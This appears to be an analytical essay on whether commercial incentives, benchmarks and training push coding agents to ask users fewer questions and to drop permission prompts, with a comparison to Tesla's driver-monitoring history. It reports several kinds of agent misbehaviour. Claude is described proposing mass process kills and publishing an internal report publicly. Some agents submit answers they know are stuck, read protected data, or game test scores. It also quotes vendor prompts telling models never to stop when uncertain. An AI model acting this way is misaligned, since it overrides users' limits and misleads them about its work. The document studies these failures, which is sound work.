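Now suppose an accident also affects other people, such as customers who can't log in to a web application, and costs them as much as it costs the user. Economists call this cost to outsiders an externality. When both losses are counted, a question is worth asking once the user's own loss exceeds $200. Users who consider only their own losses will skip some questions that are worth asking when everyone's losses are counted.

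Suppose each interruption costs the vendor $0.20 in lost business, and each accident costs it 5% of the user's loss, mainly through cancelled subscriptions. The vendor then gains from asking only when the user's loss exceeds $0.20 ÷ (0.005 × 0.05), or $800.

| Whose costs count | Cost of interruption | Cost of an accident | Ask above, if q = 1 | Ask above, if q = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | $2 | L | $400 | About $2,900 |
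| The user's and other people's | $2 | 2 × L | $200 | About $1,500 |
| The vendor's | $0.20 | 0.05 × L | $800 | About $5,900 |

The vendor's threshold is twice the user's because the vendor bears the equivalent of 10% of the interruption's cost but only 5% of the loss. If an interruption cost the vendor only $0.05, its threshold would be $200 and it would ask more often than the user wanted. A vendor has a reason to ask too little only when its share of the interruption's cost is larger than its share of the loss.

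Small gains for the vendor can come with much larger losses for everyone else. When an action could cause a $600 loss, skipping the question saves the vendor $0.20 and costs it an average of $0.15. The user saves $2 but loses an average of $3, and other people also lose an average of $3. Over a million such decisions, the vendor gains a net $50,000, while users and other people lose a net $4 million.

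The last column of the table uses the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. With prompts that ineffective, the user's threshold rises to about $2,900, so even a fully informed user would want far fewer of them. Herley (2009) argued similarly in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore computer security advice are rational, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks would do. A vendor that removes ineffective prompts may be giving users what they want.

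When prompts work badly, the vendor and the user should both want fewer of them, but the vendor's threshold is twice the user's at every value of q.

### What could widen the gap

Buyers notice interruptions immediately, but they may use an agent for months before it causes serious harm. Suppose one agent causes harm in 0.5% of risky actions and another in 1%, and a buyer tries each on 100 risky actions. The more dangerous agent will cause harm no more often than the safer one in slightly more than half of such trials. Risky actions are also rare in ordinary use. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible.

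Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Used-car sellers know more about a car's defects than buyers do. Since buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and the price buyers will pay.

Buyers of coding agents have a similar problem, because an agent's judgement about when to stop is much harder to compare than its advertised running time. A vendor that invests in better judgement may therefore be unable to charge more for it. Unlike the owner of a used car, the vendor can change its product's quality, so it is more likely to cut its investment in judgement than to leave the market.

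Harm to other people widens the gap further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about businesses that deploy agents. It calls the degree to which unverified risk affects a firm's profits the "priced liability wedge", and predicts that spending on checks will collapse toward the minimum as the wedge approaches zero. In the example, the vendor's 5% share plays the same role. At 10%, the vendor's threshold would match the user's, while at 1% it would be $4,000. The actual share depends partly on liability law.

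An interruption costs the vendor $0.20 because an annoyed customer can switch to an agent that interrupts less. If every rival interrupted equally often, switching would achieve little and the loss might fall to $0.05. A vendor that removes its prompts therefore raises the cost of asking for all the others. This competitive pressure is useful while products ask too often, but it continues once they ask the right amount. OpenAI retired its most prompt-heavy policy six days after Anthropic made auto mode the default, but this is weak evidence of such pressure. Six days is little time to copy a decision, and both companies had reason to think many prompts were useless.

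Charging by the token should give vendors a stronger reason to discourage questions than charging a flat fee. When customers pay for each token, an agent waiting for an answer earns the vendor nothing. If the agent instead guesses how to store login sessions and gets it wrong, the customer may even pay for a second run. On a flat monthly plan, that second run uses the vendor's computers without bringing in more money, unless heavier use moves the customer to a more expensive plan.

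Customers who pay by the token also have more reason to look for waste. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Per-token fees lead those businesses to use the model less, while a flat fee doesn't affect their usage.

### What could narrow it

Damage to its reputation can make a rare accident expensive for the vendor. Suppose one accident in 1,000 makes the news and costs the vendor $20,000 in sales. That adds an average of $20 to the vendor's cost per accident and lowers its threshold from $800 to $400, the same as the user's. This effect depends on the public blaming the product, because the vendor may lose few sales if people blame the developer who switched off the prompts.

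Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees and brand names. A brand lets buyers punish a seller by not buying again, which matters for products that people pay for monthly and use every day. But repeat customers learn much more about frequent mistakes than about rare ones. A developer who uses an agent for a month will know whether it often misreads requests, but may still not know whether it would delete a live database.

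Agents often guess wrong frequently enough for users to notice. Suppose Claude would pick the wrong way to store sessions half the time, and fixing the mistake costs $200 of the developer's time. A $2 question then saves the developer $100 on average. The vendor's 5% share of that is $5, more than the $0.20 it loses by interrupting. The developer and the vendor both benefit from this question, so commercial pressure should discourage questions about common, costly misunderstandings less than it discourages stops that prevent rare harms or harms to other people.

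That protection weakens when one setting removes both kinds of stop, as auto mode partly does. Suppose a developer can avoid 100 permission prompts by accepting a mode that also skips the session question. Each prompt costs $2 and protects against a 0.5% chance of losing $400, but with q at 0.136 its average benefit is about $0.27. Dropping the prompts saves the developer about $173, and losing the question costs $98, so the developer gains about $75 by switching. The developer would gain the full $173 if the mode dropped the prompts but kept the question, so such a mode could be popular even if its users didn't want fewer questions.

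Competition may also encourage safety. Tsoy finds that rivalry among businesses using a model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because having fewer accidents lowers their costs relative to their competitors'. The model's provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the value of a safer model, through the higher fee customers will pay. In the main analysis, it gains this way even though it bears none of the accident costs directly.

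Tsoy's results apply only partly to the questions an agent asks its user. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety investment never makes the model less useful. But an interruption immediately inconveniences the user, so competing firms have a reason to reduce interruptions that Tsoy's model doesn't include.

Market prices could restrain agents too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents divert computing capacity from useful work to raising their own scores, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. As agents divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that also values profit less reason to divert. But each firm ignores the risk its agents add for everyone else, so in the model's one-industry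 version, firms can install too much AI.

Pinter constructs a two-industry example in which firms install too little AI in one industry. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other. Spending more on checking agents doesn't always help either, because wages can rise and partly cancel the benefit. These results show that an externality alone doesn't establish whether a market produces too much or too little of something, or that an obvious remedy will work. They don't show how often a coding agent should stop, because Pinter's agents never decide whether to ask a person.

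### Do fewer interruptions make agents more dangerous?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people increase as users give up control. They reviewed research and product marketing and considered 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some values involve a trade-off. For instance, a more autonomous agent can save its user more time, but its errors can take longer to find and fix. They conclude that greater autonomy increases risks to safety, privacy and security, partly because steps that seem safe individually can combine to cause harm. They favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

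Their evidence consists of arguments and examples, not a comparison of accident rates. One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The possible loss was enormous, and the people checking had independent information, so q was high. A developer answering a permission prompt often has no second source to check against.

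Vendors argue that fewer prompts can make agents safer if something better replaces them. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. These examples show that Claude sometimes proposes very destructive actions and that an automated check can stop some of them without anyone watching. However, Anthropic chose them to promote auto mode, and they don't show whether a person would have refused the same actions.

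The rule can also estimate the value of adding a prompt when a classifier already checks commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. If the classifier cuts the 0.5% risk to 0.055% and a person catches about 5% of the dangerous commands that remain, a $2 prompt is worthwhile only for losses above about $70,000. Losing a live customer database could easily cost that much, which fits Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes production changes themselves.

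The result is very different when the danger is that the agent misunderstands what the user meant. When Ji and colleagues gave auto mode deliberately vague requests, it let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. If it missed that share of a 0.5% risk, about 0.4% would remain. A question the user could answer correctly would then be worth asking when the potential loss was above roughly $500, not much more than the $400 without a classifier. Anthropic's evidence supports removing many permission prompts but provides little support for discouraging clarifying questions.

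Mitchell and colleagues don't defend every approval prompt either. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. An agent in a strict sandbox still has such constraints, even if it works all night without asking for approval. Bypass mode on a developer's laptop removes most of them. The two sides therefore disagree less about routine prompts than about how much to trust automated limits when a mistake would be severe.

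Requiring approval for every action would be a poor way to settle that disagreement. Anthropic argues that such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Being able to step in is a weaker safeguard, though, when the user is asleep. Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, but its experiment with testers supports its point about friction.

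### How to tell selection from better models

An agent may ask less because it needs less help. A better model can find facts in the code that an earlier one had to ask about. Market pressure would also remove questions that only the user can answer, so the total number of questions isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Suppose researchers give three agents the same 100 tasks. In 20 of them, success depends on a preference only the user knows. In the other 80, the agents can find everything they need.

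| Questions asked | Earlier model | Better model | Model made to ask less |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 20 tasks where only the user knows | 15 | 18 | 5 |
| In the 80 tasks where the agent can find out | 30 | 6 | 19 |
| Total | 45 | 24 | 24 |

The second and third models ask equally often, but the third has stopped asking most of the questions users need. An observer couldn't tell why from its behaviour alone, because training that rewards finished tasks could have the same effect without any commercial decision.

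Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) built much of the necessary test in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated customers who reveal their preferences only when asked. A separate model rated each question's value by whether the answer was missing from the conversation, unavailable through the agent's tools, necessary for the task and something the user could supply. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking.

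The researchers also limited agents to between one and three questions per task. On average, the limits cut the estimated demand on users' attention by more than half and raised the rated value of the questions from 63.5 to 69.4 out of 100, but they also lowered the task score from 49.4 to 44.7. The limits would therefore suit users who value their time highly and disappoint others. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the demand on attention by a further 13%, with little additional loss in the task score.

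Records of harm would also help show why agents ask less. If models ask less because they have improved, the actions they take without asking should cause fewer accidents for users and for other people. If vendors have cut useful questions, accidents should become more common in the cases where the agent used to ask. The increase should be largest for accidents that harm people other than the user, because the vendor loses least from those.

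The data Anthropic has published are mixed. Its own staff intervened less often over time, which suggests that Claude needed less help, but this measures interventions by people, not questions from Claude. The longest turns grew smoothly, which suggests causes besides capability. Anthropic interprets both results as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. On that view, agents were still stopping too often in early 2026, so a later fall in questions could be an improvement.

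Comparing the same model under different commercial arrangements would test the role of incentives more directly. If the model asks fewer useful questions when the vendor charges by the token than when customers pay a flat fee, with the same tasks and instructions, better capability can't explain the difference. A vendor could also give users a separate switch for clarifying questions, set on or off at random for new accounts. If many more people turned the questions on than off, the vendor's product had been asking less than its users wanted. The experiment would still leave out other people a wrong guess might harm.

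## Do benchmarks and training reward not asking?

A model can learn to ask less even if its developers don't want it to. Developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and train them on similar tasks. A coding benchmark typically gives the agent a request, usually with no user available to answer questions, then runs hidden tests on the finished code and awards a point if they pass.

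In a hypothetical benchmark version of the login task, the agent could store sessions in three ways. The hidden tests accept only one, and the request doesn't specify which. With the right one, the agent writes working code 90% of the time.

- An agent that guesses picks the right method one time in three, so it passes 30% of the time and earns 0.3 points on average.
- An agent that stops to ask gets no reply. It hands in no code and earns 0.
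- If the benchmark adds a simulated user, a second model that knows the answer, an agent that asks passes 90% of the time. With a charge of 0.1 for the interruption, it earns 0.8.

Without the simulated user, even a guess that worked 1% of the time would score higher on average than asking, because a wrong guess loses no points. A benchmark could also correct this by deducting points for failed guesses. With any deduction above about 0.43, guessing would average below zero, and the agent would do better to stop.

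In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. If it guesses in eight of ten attempts at the login task and asks in the others, typically two or three of the guesses will pass and both attempts that asked will score zero. Training then shifts the model toward guessing.

Some benchmarks avoid penalising useful questions by leaving out vague tasks. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, excludes those that human reviewers found underspecified. Never asking doesn't lower an agent's score on it, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent would ask when it should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks of this kind encourage companies to deploy agents whose judgement nobody has tested.

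### What agents gain by asking

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used those 500 issues to test how asking questions affects models' success. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer summary of each issue. The study then compared how many issues six models fixed with the full text, with only the summary, and with the summary plus access to a simulated user who had the full text. In the last setting, the models had to ask questions.

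Asking raised the number of issues fixed by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full information, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the simulated user replied at once and was probably more cooperative than most people, and the summaries left out more detail than vague GitHub issues usually do.

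The researchers then made questions optional and gave each model either a full issue or a summary. They tried three prompts, ranging from a neutral one, which allowed questions, to a strong one, which called them critical to success.

| Model | Failed to ask when needed: neutral prompt | Strong prompt | Asked when not needed: neutral prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
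| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement didn't help most models judge when to ask. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, while DeepSeek-v2 asked less. Only Sonnet 4 both asked fewer unnecessary questions and skipped fewer necessary ones. The test counted questions only in the first three turns, so it may have missed some from the Sonnet models, which tend to explore the code before asking.

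Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when asking was optional. When the researchers required it to ask, it asked about six questions per task and obtained slightly more information than Sonnet 4 did with four, so it was evidently able to ask useful ones. It also tended to search for file locations that the user had just given it, as though following a fixed routine for SWE-Bench problems. Training on tasks with no user could produce this behaviour, but the experiment can't confirm that it did.

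### Tests that score the questions

HiL-Bench, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice missing information while they work. Each of its 300 software and database-query tasks lacks three to five details that the agent needs. One database task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person answers only those that target a missing detail. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, so guessing rarely worked.

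In the table, a task counts as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The first figure in each pair shows results when the model had full information, and the second shows results when it had to ask.

| Model | Database tasks passed | Missing details resolved | Software tasks passed | Missing details resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 23.5% |
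| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 34.6% |

The pass rates understate how willing the models were to ask, because one missed detail fails the whole task. If an agent has a 60% chance of resolving each of four details, independently of the others, it will resolve all four only 13% of the time. The share of details resolved is a fairer measure, but it was still below 40% for every model on software tasks.

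To discourage agents from asking about everything, HiL-Bench also reports a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that target a missing detail, and recall is the share of missing details resolved. If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five missing details, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its combined score is 14.5%. Opus 4.6 scored highest on database tasks, at 57.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on software tasks, at 41.1%. The score doesn't weight questions by their stakes, so a question that would save a live database counts the same as one about a date format.

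The models also failed for different reasons. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. Ordinary benchmarks would encourage this, since they score a wrong answer no lower than a question. Another possible explanation is that the model didn't realise a question would help.

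In other tests from 2026, models varied widely in how they sought clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites one of these, LHAW by Pu and colleagues, which has 285 deliberately incomplete tasks.

### How the scoring changes the winner

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and did not reply when a model asked a question. The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, totaling 20,160 runs.

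Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the complete tasks but in only 12.5% when the goal was missing. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised the estimated success rate with a missing goal to 36.6%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user supplies everything the agent needs.

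Crediting questions in this way changed which harness ranked first. Agents completed 22.2% of the incomplete tasks in Codex and 19.9% in NullClaw. But they asked for clarification in 26.6% of NullClaw runs, compared with at most 10.7% in any other harness. Under the estimate, NullClaw led Codex by 6.4 percentage points. A developer who chose by the original scores would have picked Codex, where agents asked less, even though NullClaw could be more useful with a person available.

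How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, although NullClaw accounts for much of the difference. Two products built on the same model may therefore ask at very different rates.

A checker that looks only at finished work can reward agents for breaking a user's rules. When the researchers removed a task's constraints, such as a ban on reading protected data, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions. Every completed run broke one of the missing rules, so the success rate was zero. It would be unfair to blame an agent for every rule it never received, but a tool that reaches protected data might have prompted a question. The agents seldom asked, and giving them credit for the questions they did ask raised the success rate to only 3.2%.

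### Training models to ask

Rewards can also encourage questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by giving it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a missing detail and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also earned up to one point, in proportion to the share of missing details it had found.

When four details are missing, an agent that asks four good questions and two irrelevant ones scores 2 points, while an agent that asks nothing scores 0. An agent that finds all four details by asking fifty questions scores −2.4, assuming the other 46 are irrelevant or repeated. Each new detail is worth 0.55 points, including its quarter of the final reward, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. The scoring therefore gives little weight to the user's attention.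 Raising the deduction for each irrelevant or repeated question from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the required chance to about 48%.

After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks, even though it was rewarded for finding details, not for passing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks. Every task had something missing, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the trained model would refrain from asking questions when a request was already complete.

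*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a more general method, which scores each of a model's responses by simulating how the conversation might continue. In the login example, a question judged alone earns nothing because it produces no code, but it can earn the full 0.8 if the reward includes the user's answer and the code that follows. *Asking What Matters* (2026) focuses on which questions are worth asking. It measures how different types of missing information affect success on software tasks, then uses the results to design the training.

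Anthropic rewards Claude for pausing in ambiguous training situations and wants it to distinguish gaps it can fill through research from preferences that only the user can settle. Claude's constitution, the document of principles that guides its training, encourages similar behavior. But if most of a model's training tasks reward only finished work, a smaller number of ambiguous ones may not be enough to offset their effect.

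### What vendors tell models to do

Developers can change how often a model asks questions without retraining it by writing instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers developers a prompt that tells the model to "never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The prompt instead tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, continue, and record the assumption for the user.

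OpenAI presented this as an option for developers who wanted the model to act more autonomously, and the same guide has prompts for making GPT-5 less eager. The guide also recommends that an agent ask at a lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file or making a payment than before running a search, which fits the previous section's rule for when to ask. But the persistence prompt's reason for not asking, that the model can always adjust later, doesn't hold if the model has deleted a database with no backup.

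OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* more bluntly calls the model "overly deferential" and recommends the same prompt, because developers often want the model to "just do things". While testing GPT-5, Cursor also found that occasional requests for clarification created unnecessary friction in longer tasks, and told the model to "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan. Cursor reasoned that users see code edits as proposals and can reject them. This reasoning holds for the choice of session storage, provided the user notices it.

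OpenAI went further in the instructions for its own coding agent. Its *Codex Prompting Guide* tells the model to make reasonable assumptions and "not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked", and its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex repeats the wording. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) found similar instructions in Codex's system prompt for models outside the Codex series.

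GPT-5.3-Codex also resolved the fewest missing details in HiL-Bench. Codex's prompt probably doesn't explain this, because Trinh and colleagues ran every model in SWE-Agent, a separate harness. OpenAI may have trained the model toward the goal that the prompt describes, but the benchmark can't establish that.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is by default more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions. OpenAI designed it this way to make it a better collaborator, but concedes that it may stop when users expect it to continue.

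The same guide offers several prompts to make Astra ask less. One tells it to treat phrases like "can you..." as instructions to act, whereas Claude Code's classifier treats "can we fix this?" as only a question. Another tells Astra to finish all the work it already has authority to do before asking, so that the user can approve a concrete result. In the login task, the agent might prepare the whole session migration, then ask before running it on the live database. The user would know exactly what they were approving, but the work would be wasted if the agent had chosen the wrong storage method.

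Anthropic also lets developers choose whether Claude acts or waits when the user's intent is unclear. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, quotes an optional prompt from Anthropic's guide that tells Claude to infer the most useful action and proceed. The prompt also tells Claude to look up missing details instead of guessing, which helps only if Claude can find the answer. The guide has a cautious alternative for developers who want Claude to wait for explicit instructions.

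### Are models asking less over time?

The available comparisons don't show that models are asking less. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases where it needed to, down from 81% for Sonnet 3.5. GPT-5.4 resolved more missing details than GPT-5.3-Codex in both parts of HiL-Bench, though the latter is a coding model rather than a general one. OpenAI says Astra asks more than its predecessors but hasn't published a rate. Comparing results across benchmarks wouldn't help, because the tasks, harnesses and definitions of a useful question differ.

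There is stronger evidence that models ask too little when they lack information they need. In both Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench, most models often went without answers that were available and would have helped. Benchmarks that can't credit a question probably contribute, since they give developers no reason to fix the problem. None of these studies trained two copies of the same model, one with a user to consult and one without, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from training.

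Prompts and modes such as Claude Code's auto mode discourage questions, so users may also see fewer of them even if models become more willing to ask. Researchers could separate the two effects by running successive models on the same tasks with incomplete instructions, once with a neutral prompt and once with the vendor's product settings. If newer models asked useful questions more often than older ones under the neutral prompt but less often under the product settings, training would be improving their judgement while the product kept users from benefiting.

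## What does driver assistance show about nagging and marketing?

Carmakers have dealt with unwelcome interruptions for longer than the makers of coding agents have. Partial automation, called Level 2 on a scale from the standards body SAE International, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system can't handle a situation. Drivers with little to do tend to stop paying attention, so the car monitors them, using either sensors that detect whether somebody is holding the steering wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then plays a sound, and some cars eventually disable the system. Many drivers call these reminders nags.

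American regulators have opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that involved driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Coding agents don't have a record that long, so the history of these cars can help show whether a vendor loosens checks that its customers dislike, and what makes it tighten them again.

Hands-free and eyes-free driving are easy to confuse. A hands-free system, such as GM's Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but still requires them to watch the road. An eyes-free system would also let them look away, which no Level 2 system does. Hands-free driving is like letting Claude run commands without approval while the developer watches the terminal, and eyes-free driving is more like starting the agent and going to bed. A driver can go from watching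 the road to looking away without changing a setting, just because the car has handled the last hour well.

### Drivers who passed the check

Tesla called its basic driver-assistance system Autopilot. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas that were steering themselves.

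The investigation grew to cover 956 reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. Of the remaining 467 crashes, the Tesla hit something in its path in 211, lost grip on a slippery road in 145, and left the road in 111 after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

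Many of the drivers had time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for a car at 70 miles an hour to travel more than 150 metres. In 19, it was visible for at least ten seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with records of how the driver responded, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

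These drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A hand resting on the wheel satisfies the sensor whether or not the driver is watching the road, much as a click satisfies a permission prompt even if the developer hasn't read it. NHTSA's figures cover only crashes, so they can't show how often a reminder made a driver look up in time. They also don't compare inattention among drivers using Autopilot with inattention among those driving without it.

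NHTSA compared Tesla with other manufacturers and called it an outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a permissive driver-assistance system. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and its automatic steering switched off if they overrode it. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. NHTSA argues that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from getting involved. The design also left some drivers unaware that the car was no longer steering. In 43 of the 55 accidental switch-offs that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

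For coding agents, this suggests that correcting the agent should be easy and shouldn't end the run. It also suggests that a more capable agent may need a stronger check than a weaker one, because a developer who watches an agent that fails every ten minutes may stop watching one that fails once a month.

### The recall and its results

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars, although it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that didn't require a garage visit. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and eventually suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

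NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, by the end of 2025. A vendor of coding agents can change its users' defaults just as widely, but an update can loosen a check as easily as tighten it.

NHTSA soon doubted that the remedy was adequate and opened a new inquiry in April 2024. The document that opened it, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in the four and a half months after the update, or about four a month. NHTSA had counted 216 such crashes, or about 17 a month, over roughly the last year it analysed before the recall. That looks like an improvement, but some cars received the update late, NHTSA may not yet have had reports of the latest crashes, and it doesn't give the distance the cars had driven.

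Tesla also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Such a safeguard mainly helps people who already want it, because the drivers who most dislike reminders, and probably need them most, are the least likely to turn it on.

### Did Tesla relax its reminders?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was willing to reduce reminders even while NHTSA was investigating them. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, also drives on city streets but still requires supervision. Bishop (2023) recounts in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that a Twitter user proposed that people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience should stop getting alerts about keeping their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into the planned change.

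The proposal treats experience as a reason for less monitoring, and many Claude Code users seem to do the same. Experience teaches a driver where the system tends to fail, but it may also make the driver complacent, which the alerts exist to counter. A record of 10,000 miles isn't enough to tell which has happened.

Later changes went in both directions. The table draws on Tesla's recall report and on UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays reporting by the website Electrek.

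| Date | Change | Where | Direction | Regulator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | More prominent alerts, and suspension for repeated inattention | United States | Tighter | NHTSA had investigated for over two years |
| 2024 | A cabin camera takes over, and FSD drivers may let go of the wheel at any speed | United States | Looser for hands, while the camera still monitors attention | None reported |
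| By November 2026 | Fewer reminders in FSD | United States | Looser | None reported |
| November 2026 | Earlier warnings, and hands on the wheel above 130 km/h | Netherlands | Tighter | The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested and approved the update |

Tesla's 2024 change is the hardest to judge. A camera can interrupt fewer attentive drivers than a wheel sensor does and can also detect when someone looks down at a phone, so it could both reduce nagging and improve safety. Anthropic makes a similar case for replacing permission prompts with a classifier. In Tesla's case, the argument depends on how well the camera works and how strictly the company responds to what it detects.

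Musk has since suggested that Tesla will be less strict. In November 2025 he told shareholders that the company would effectively allow texting at the wheel within a month or two, and in December he told an owner that whether texting was allowed depended on surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and Tesla's terms still make the driver responsible. NHTSA later asked the company to explain Musk's post about texting, along with other marketing claims.

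The difference between Tesla's American and European policies is the best evidence that regulation matters here. Tesla was relaxing reminders in the United States while preparing stricter ones for Europe, so technology alone can't explain the change. UA.News doesn't report whether RDW demanded the stricter version or Tesla offered it to help get approved. Ten other countries have recognised the Dutch approval, and EU member states have yet to vote on extending it across the bloc, so Tesla had good reason to appear cautious. The regulator's influence may come from controlling access to a market rather than any particular rule.

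Outsiders can't easily check whether the European system is safer. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked to keep the safety file supporting its European approval sealed.

### Did buyers punish reminders?

Some owners want to escape monitoring. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, describes people who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the car drives. The 43 sleeping drivers in Popa's headline prompted a congressman to ask NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works at all. Neither report shows how common this behaviour is, because people rarely post videos of drivers watching the road.

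Annoyance also doesn't prove that reminders reduced Tesla's sales. Any rise in FSD subscriptions after the company dropped its hands-on rule could also have come from a price cut the same year. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that Tesla cut the monthly price from $199 to $99 in April 2024. Musk's remarks to shareholders are better evidence of what the company believes, because he presented looser monitoring as an improvement to the product.

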